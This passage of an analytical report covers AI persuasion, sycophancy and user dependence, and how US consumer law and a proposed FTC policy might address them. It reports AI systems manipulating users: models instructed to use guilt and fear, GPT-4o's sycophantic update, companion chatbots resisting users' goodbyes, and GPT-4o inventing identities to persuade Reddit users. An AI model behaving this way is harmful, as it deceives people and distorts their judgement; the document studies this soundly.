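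The gap between the groups reflects both harm done by the manipulative assistants and help given by the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the neutral assistant led people to switch to the best option in about 32% of cases, compared with around 5% for the manipulative ones. Without a group that decided alone, it isn't possible to separate the two effects. The choices were also hypothetical. Even so, for the sales case, the result suggests that a retailer doesn't need a sophisticated script, and that an instruction to favour a bad product may be enough.

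Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two invented food supplements. The control group read cards that favoured one side. This is a stricter comparison than a chat on no particular topic, because it isolates what a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro added to one-sided information. Some participants talked with a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others with a version that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.

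The results varied by subject. On investments, both versions changed people's choices more than the cards did and made them more willing to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not to donate money. The model was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs people already leaned towards less than the cards did. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison.

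In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to be manipulative contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt, compared with 8.8% from the model without those instructions. The two versions were about equally good at changing opinions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging an outside group was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt mainly with people who are already resisting.

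### Elections and influence operations

If models can out-argue champion debaters, campaigns that use them might win more often. The midterm elections of November 2026 were a good opportunity to test this, because dozens of campaigns had AI agents text voters. Not all the candidates were enthusiastic about AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican district of West Virginia, used the agents despite being "personally pretty against AI", he told CBS News.

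The largest obstacle was getting voters to reply. Tadepalli cites the CBS report on a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded to its chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. Santalucia sells the service and may have been describing its better campaigns, but even at his rates, at least nine in ten people never answer.

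Replies to a chatbot also don't show whether it changed anyone's vote. Wisconsin Public Radio describes a virtual assistant that texted undecided voters before the state's 2026 supreme court election, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but the victory alone is no evidence of whether the assistant helped, since a campaign can win or lose whether or not its tools work. To find out, the group behind the assistant would have had to leave a random set of voters uncontacted and compare their turnout or opinions with those of the voters it texted.

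Tadepalli relies on evidence about the midterms as a whole. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If those advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. Polls that miss by four points can't reveal a shift of a few tenths of a point. Most of that money also paid for advertisements, which are one-way messages that are cheaper to make with AI. The experiments in which models beat experts involved conversations, which were far less common in campaigns.

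Covert influence operations provide a second kind of evidence, since their operators are willing to lie. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. According to Tadepalli, none rated above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued against US chip export controls, and doubts that they convinced anyone.

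OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and operations that fool people may be harder to catch. The operations in that first report also mostly posted messages instead of arguing with individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations that hold two-way text conversations, so the early failures may not predict how well later operations will persuade people.

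One unauthorised experiment found strong persuasion outside the laboratory. Linch recounts that researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users in changing people's minds. The model made up identities as it posted, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. But members of that forum have asked to hear the other side, so the experiment did not face the obstacle that made the text campaigns fail.

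Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that fears about AI persuasion are overstated. They point out that AI did not dominate real campaigns, and argue that mass persuasion has small effects whatever the tools. Linch rates current models between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. The experiments alone would support a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible outside them.

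Tadepalli argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the model as a trustworthy source. This explains most of the discrepancy without casting doubt on the experiments. It does not show that AI persuasion will stay weak outside them, because some persuaders already have people's attention.

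### Reach, uptake and effect

The average shift across everyone a campaign contacts is the share of people who engage multiplied by the average shift among those who do, so low engagement can make a large shift small overall. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 17,000 of them (1.7%) reply. If each person who replies moves 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across everyone texted is about 0.2 points.

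The calculation assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation and is as easy to persuade as a paid participant. It also assumes that people who ignore the text don't change their minds, and that no rival campaign is texting the same voters. The first assumption is generous, and if only 15% of those who reply stay for a real conversation, the average falls to about 0.03 points. But if 10% of voters replied, the top of Santalucia's range, and all of them had full conversations, the average would be 1.3 points.

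A shift of 0.2 points on a scale of agreement doesn't mean that 0.2% of voters switch sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees. Chen and colleagues also counted how many people supported the policy at all, and found that their chatbot increased support by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points about a month later. Among 17,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,200 new supporters at first and 850 a month later. The campaign in the earlier example needed 2,501 of a million voters to switch, so a well-timed text campaign could come close to deciding that election if every new supporter of the policy also switched their vote. Fewer probably would, because voters care about more than one policy.

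Buying attention is expensive. Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two statements. Across three ways of recruiting people, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements.

That comparison favors chatbots because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's measured effect survives outside an experiment, then used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot kept its entire effect. With the median answer, 14%, the cost of an advertisement per persuaded voter drops from $100 to about $7, making video far cheaper than the chatbot. The chatbot's effect would presumably shrink outside the experiment too, which would widen the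 gap.

The developer of a tilted assistant, by contrast, doesn't have to buy anyone's attention. People open the assistant themselves, often several times a day and usually for some other reason, and they tend to trust what it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots about politics can shift people's views. They also warn that even if every campaign has equal access to AI models, influence could pass to the AI suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

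Suppose that 600,000 of the same 1,000,000 voters use the assistant, and that a third of them, 200,000 people, ask it something related to rent control in the months before a vote. If the tilted answers move each of those people by 2 points, less than a sixth of the effect in the experiments, the average shift across all voters is 0.4 points.

| Scenario (all assumed) | People who engage | Shift for each | Average over 1,000,000 voters |
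|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, and every reply becomes a full conversation | 17,000 | 13 points | 0.22 points |
| Texts, and 15% of replies do | 2,550 | 13 points | 0.03 points |
| Texts, with a 10% reply rate and full conversations | 100,000 | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| Tilted assistant, weak effect | 200,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Tilted assistant, moderate effect | 200,000 | 2 points | 0.4 points |

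All the figures for the assistant are illustrative. The most uncertain is the shift per person, because the experiments measured models that were trying to win an argument, and slightly tilting an answer to a practical question is much weaker persuasion. To match the text campaign's 0.22 points, the assistant would have to move each of the 200,000 people by about 1.1 points, which seems plausible but has not been established.

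There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Some users consult several assistants, which may lean different ways, and most will also hear about rent control from other people. The effect also depends on what users would have read otherwise. A tilted answer might still leave them better informed than a campaign leaflet would.

Still, the assistant has two advantages over the text campaign. A rival campaign can text the same voters with the opposite message, but it cannot change what the assistant tells them. The effect of one conversation mostly wears off within a year, but the assistant can renew it whenever the subject comes up.

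## Dependence and gradual changes of belief in ordinary use

The developer in the tilted-assistant case wants its users to reach a particular opinion. But an assistant can also change users' beliefs, or become hard to give up, without anyone at the company intending it. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users tend to like a model that agrees with them, seems to care about them and keeps the conversation going.

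### How approval shapes a model

After training a model to predict text, a developer has it answer many prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure accuracy or safety, and others come from people's ratings. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, so the rating reflects how the answer feels, not how a month of similar answers would affect them. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree more.

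An update that OpenAI started releasing on 24 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

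OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

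This is good evidence that user approval can favour behaviour the developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about dependence, since OpenAI did not report whether anyone came to rely on the model more during those few days. The company also couldn't say how much each change had contributed.

Commercial measures can have the same effect as ratings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable to measure, but the return rate also rises when people find it hard to stay away,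 so the rate alone can't show why they return.

Training on approval doesn't have to make a model more likely to take over users' judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. The study used 360 artificial conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement, for example by giving a moral verdict. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the one it rated highest. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as Claude's answers did without selection. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it didn't encourage the behaviour but did little to discourage it.

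### What agreement does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* paper on users who preferred sycophantic answers, also measured how such answers affect people. The researchers first compared the answers of 11 models with those of humans and found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. These rates may be lower now, since GPT-4o was among the models tested and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes its successor, GPT-5, as less sycophantic.

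Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human made a difference to these judgements.

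People assigned to the sycophantic model were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. This is the basis for "dependence" in the paper's title, but it isn't dependence as defined here, because wanting to use something again after one conversation doesn't mean it is hard to give up. The comparison had no neutral group, so the results may partly reflect how people reacted to criticism. Even so, random assignment makes the study good evidence that sycophancy changes judgement, at least for a short time. Someone who consults such a model after every quarrel might apologise less often for years without holding any belief that looks strange.

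### Warmth, memory and goodbyes

A single chat can't show whether attachment builds up, so for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed people for a month. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a pattern of activity inside the open model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life.

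They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked with a model only once and answered questions a month later.

| Outcome over the four weeks | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
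|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher (out of 100) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | 2.7 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | No clear difference |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | No clear difference |

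People's enjoyment and their attachment moved in opposite directions. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, especially with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be ordinary regret at losing it. A single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later, which suggests that repetition matters.

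Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency forming. About 23% of participants showed it. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with personal topics. These figures are suggestive at best, because the researchers inferred the pattern from trends in questionnaire answers, not from a clinical diagnosis, and the evidence for the one-in-23 figure was only moderately strong.

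Several other results were null or unexpected. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. OpenAI had similarly found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. People who discussed personal topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked with an AI once. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on attachment, and the warmest put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version with the strongest effects, so making models slightly warmer could increase attachment.

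Companion apps can also prolong sessions directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* documents this on six apps, using a GPT model that posed as a user. After four replies from an app's chatbot, the model sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the study collected 200 answers from each app. Some chatbots ignored the goodbye and carried on, and others asked a string of questions that pressed for a reply. Because the users were simulated, this part of the study could measure what the apps do but not whether anyone becomes dependent as a result.

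A result from Kirk and colleagues suggests why a goodbye is a sensitive moment. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They reported more sadness at the end of conversations than the others, 66 points compared with 36. If users of companion apps are similar, a message that makes people feel guilty for leaving will mostly reach those who are already attached.

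### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known trial of whether chatbots make their users lonelier leaves the question open. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

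Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show that longer use caused the differences. For example, a breakup during the month could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier.

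On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that their study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomly assigned features had mixed effects. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavier use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Even these comparisons aren't purely causal. The engaging voice led people to talk for about 6 minutes a day, compared with 4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect and can also make the groups less alike in other ways.

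*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Longer sessions were linked to loneliness only through problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or interferes with the rest of life. Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they had few friends.

### From rare conversations to large numbers

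In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The estimate was also 0.15% for conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users, which makes 0.15% more than 1.2 million people and 0.07% more than 560,000. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is accurate as a share of all users.

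The figures cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of this. People who are already suicidal or psychotic use ChatGPT too, and some of them will tell it how they feel. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT, or with a different version of it. Some might have been worse off. Among the crises in the New York Times investigation, The Decoder mentions nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. Such cases can show a lot about how a chatbot treated a particular person, but not how often this happens.

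Rare events are also hard to count. A detection method that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users would produce 800,000 false cases among 800 million users, not far below the total for heightened attachment. It could also miss people whose attachment never shows in what they write. Because the estimates cover one week, the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

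OpenAI published the estimates along with changes to its default model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In test conversations about emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 out of 1 and the October version scored 0.976, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. So a developer can change within two months how a model responds to an attached user. These tests don't measure whether users then become less attached.

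Sharma and colleagues used software to assess how Claude behaved and how the user seemed in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300), they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of them then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

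These rates are also uncertain, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. The software's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one.

In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and to those in which they had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Training on ratings might therefore correct harm that users recognise, but it could reinforce false beliefs for which they are grateful.

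Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

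### A vulnerable few, or everyone a little

Premise 2 of the argument for a gap is that the effect grows with use and reach and has no natural threshold. For dependence, the claim about reach is plausible, because if the same share of users is affected, twice as many users means twice as many cases. The claim about use depends on whether each extra hour does a little harm to almost everyone or serious harm to a few people.

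In much of the usage data, signs of emotional dependence are concentrated among a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among them, most people rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs the researchers looked for, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a small number showed such signs in more than half of their conversations. In the 28-day trial, the roughly 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most showed the clearest increases in dependence and declines in socialising. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that the risk of distortion was higher when users were in distress or already relied heavily on Claude.

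The experiments suggest that the effects extend beyond lonely people. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults and found that warm models increased attachment on average. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected judgement across ages, personalities and levels of familiarity with AI. Loneliness doesn't seem to be necessary for dependence either. *Chatbot Companionship* describes one of the two groups with the most problematic use as "fulfilled".

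These results don't establish whether there is a threshold. Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines to their data, which assumes that every extra minute has the same effect. The comparison by tenths of users doesn't rely on that assumption, but each tenth contained only about 98 people, too few to detect a small effect among moderate users. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for four hours every night.

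If each of an app's 10 million users spent 2 minutes less with other people every day, they would lose 20 million minutes a day in total. If instead 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, each lost 3 hours a day, the total would be only 2.7 million minutes. But losing 3 hours a day could end a marriage, while most people would never notice losing 2 minutes. A court could recognise the 15,000 as injured if it had proof that the app was responsible, so the argument that the law has a gap is stronger when the harm is spread thinly across all users.

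Current evidence supports premise 2 more strongly for changes of judgement, which appear in ordinary people after one conversation, than for dependence, whose most serious forms seem to be concentrated in a small share of users. Developers could learn more from the kind of user trial they already run. OpenAI briefly gave the sycophantic GPT-4o to a small number of users and checked whether they liked it. With users' consent, it could randomly assign people to warmer or cooler versions for six months, then ask who they still see and whether they have tried to cut down their use.

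## Deception and unfairness in consumer law

In Section 5 of the FTC Act, Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and left the FTC and the courts to decide what those words cover. It did not list the forbidden practices because, as the FTC explained in a 1980 letter to two senators, lawmakers expected any complete list to go out of date quickly and leave loopholes. The FTC can therefore apply the same law to chatbots and door-to-door salesmen. Whether that law can address a practice that changes millions of people slightly depends on how officials and judges define a few ordinary words, especially "injury" and "consumer".

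### The test for deception

The test for deception comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do about a product or service.

Officials can establish deception without finding anyone who was deceived. They look at the whole transaction, so a chatbot could deceive a customer through the overall impression a conversation gives, even if every sentence in it is true. Sellers have no general duty to volunteer everything a buyer would like to know. Leaving something out is deceptive only if it makes a claim misleading or leaves the buyer with a reasonable but false expectation.

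The requirement that consumers act reasonably protects companies from eccentric misreadings. The 1983 letter quotes an older decision under which a baker doesn't have to correct people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a company aims at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. Its example is a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially ready to believe in it. By the same reasoning, an official judging a companion app marketed to lonely people should consider how an ordinary lonely person would react. The FTC generally doesn't act against obvious exaggeration or against honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand.

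The FTC treats materiality as the same thing as injury. If consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, that counts as injury, and nobody has to prove that they lost money, which matters for assistants that most people use free of charge.

The choice must concern a product or service, though. Suppose a user picked an assistant over its rivals believing it was neutral, and its one-sided answers then led the user to oppose rent control. Only the choice of assistant concerns a product, so deception law can't address the one-sided answers except through what the user believed about the assistant.

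### The test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against whatever it saw as violations of public policy. In a later FTC speech, an official called this a misuse of the power and said it had alarmed Congress. The 1980 letter narrowed the power, and in 1994 Congress wrote the narrower version into law. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Public policy can support such a finding but can't be its main basis.

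Under a footnote to the 1980 letter, an injury can be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people". An appeals court repeated the point in 1985, in a decision quoted in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). The footnote is the best evidence against the claim, in premise 3 of the argument for a gap, that consumer law deals only with particular wrongs to particular people. The FTC can add up losses that no individual would sue over. It also doesn't need a complaint from a victim to bring a case, only reason to believe that a company is breaking the law and a judgment that the case would serve the public interest.

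In the earlier companion app example, 10 million users each spend 2 minutes less with other people every day, a combined loss of more than 330,000 hours a day. Even valued at $5 an hour, that time is worth about $600 million a year.

It is less clear whether the FTC could count those hours. In *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 case about a website that fraudsters used to write cheques on other people's accounts, a federal appeals court accepted the time and trouble that victims spent on getting their money back. However, those people had lost money first, and presumably they did not enjoy the time they spent recovering it. Two minutes with a chatbot that someone likes talking to is a much weaker claim. The FTC also disregards "trivial or merely speculative" harm, and its letter gives no method for telling a small harm from a trivial one.

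The kind of harm matters as well as the amount. Most substantial injuries involve money, though unwarranted risks to health or safety can also qualify. Emotional effects ordinarily don't, so the FTC won't ban an advertisement just because it offends some viewers' social beliefs. The FTC says emotional effects might qualify in extreme cases where someone can also demonstrate a tangible injury, and it compares these cases to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

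Small injuries can be added together, but only if each person counted has suffered one. This is the difficulty with the 2,501 voters whose changed minds decide an election. Even if the result harms everyone else, the statute requires an injury to *consumers*, and people don't vote as consumers. Premise 3 is therefore wrong as stated. More accurately, consumer law can combine many small wrongs, as long as each is a wrong to someone as a consumer.

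Even a substantial injury is not unfair if people could reasonably have avoided it. The FTC expects consumers to shop around and steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. The 1980 letter cites furnace repairmen who took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until customers paid for parts or services, and a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. Sellers also may not exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. The FTC admits that undue influence is hard to define, and says that in advertising it acts only against practices close to coercion that cause significant injury.

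Finally, officials weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice and the burden of stopping it, including any loss of innovation. Companion apps would probably do fairly well on this step, because many of their users enjoy them.

European consumer law is similarly limited to economic decisions. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Distortion means getting people to take a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission counts scrolling further down a feed as a transactional decision, so staying in a conversation with an AI companion might also count, but deciding how to vote would not.

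### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The most direct attempt to apply deception law to what people learn from a model is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump ordered it in December 2025. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the FTC had 90 days to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require changes to AI outputs, but took more than six months. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the draft, and comments closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed.

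The FTC's reasoning starts with advertising. PPC Land (2026) lists slogans that the proposal cites, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such language a promise, partly explicit and partly implied, that AI systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. Users reasonably rely on that promise, and the FTC cites a finding that more than 90% of them do no further fact-checking. By this reasoning, a developer that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal is selling something different from what it advertised.

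The developer's motive makes no difference. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it considers "historical injustices". Ordinary errors are not deceptive in themselves, because they come from the limits of the technology, but a company could still deceive people about how often they occur.

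Under this theory, the wrong is a single design decision that affects every user of the model. The FTC would have to show that the developer had a hidden objective and that users would have cared about it, but it would not have to find a user who had changed sides on rent control or estimate how many points public opinion had moved.

The theory may apply to more than ideology. Inside Privacy describes it as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". A company that trained an assistant to bring people back every day while advertising it as a source of the best possible answers would also have an undisclosed objective. A case about engagement would follow the same logic, but it would extend the theory beyond the FTC's own examples, which concern ideology, public pressure and liability under state law.

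A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what they expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Allowing this defense fits the idea of deception, since people who know about a bias can discount it, but the model remains biased. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, telling people that they were talking with an AI did not make the chatbot less persuasive. A notice naming the actual bias might work better, though some users would stop noticing it within a week.

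Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that hidden steering can deceive people but objects that the FTC has assumed what it should prove. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. He considers a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner" to be puffery, a kind of boast that the 1983 letter does not treat as deceptive. He argues that the fact-checking figure shows that people rely on AI, but not what they expect of its training. He also points out that the FTC itself accepts that models pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this.

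Sayyed also finds the proposal selective. It exempts undisclosed limits for cybersecurity but treats undisclosed steering towards equity as suspect, although either can prevent users from getting what they asked for. He would limit the theory to checkable claims, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named, and exclude the viewpoint of its answers.

Much of this is a demand for evidence, and the FTC could supply some of that evidence by surveying each company's customers about what they expect. A survey would probably help the FTC in the case of the tilted assistant, because few people can expect an assistant to have a secret position on rent control. Sayyed's narrower theory would be a bigger obstacle, because every sentence the assistant writes about rent control is true and only the selection of facts is skewed.

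### The claim to override state law

The proposal's second aim, which has drawn most of the criticism, concerns state AI laws. Colorado's revised AI law, due to take effect in January 2027, can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. The FTC worries that a developer might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid that liability. It argues that obeying a state law is no defence to deception and that, in the words of its announcement, federal law displaces such a statute "to the extent it conflicts" with Section 5. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never wrote it into the FTC Act.

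EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, replies that the FTC has no authority to do this. Only Congress can make such a law, and its attempts to stop states from regulating AI have failed. EPIC argues that a policy statement is an attempt to get the same result without a vote. It also denies that compliance deceives anyone, since reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not discriminate against them. It adds that biased algorithms can themselves be unfair under Section 5. In an earlier case, the FTC found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had caused substantial injury with a facial recognition system it had failed to test properly.

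Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), take much the same view of preemption. They also argue that developers shape every answer through the training data they choose and the way they refine the model afterwards, so a model has no neutral output for a developer to distort.

The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, weakens its preemption claim most. As Sayyed points out, a developer can satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and telling users that it has done so. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with federal law too. The FTC might answer, as Arnold & Porter suggests, that state laws create an obstacle to federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, but that seems a weak reason to override a state legislature.

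EPIC's objection about the FTC's authority looks sound, but it concerns preemption and does not affect the theory of deception. The FTC could drop its preemption claim against Colorado and still sue the developer of a biased assistant. It would then face free-speech objections, which Arnold & Porter expects companies to raise, and the court would not have to defer to its interpretation.

### Investigations, lawsuits and a ban in Texas

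Enforcers are already using consumer law against dangers quite unlike misleading advertising. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The FTC formally demanded documents two weeks later, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. It also reports that the FTC plans to make executives testify.

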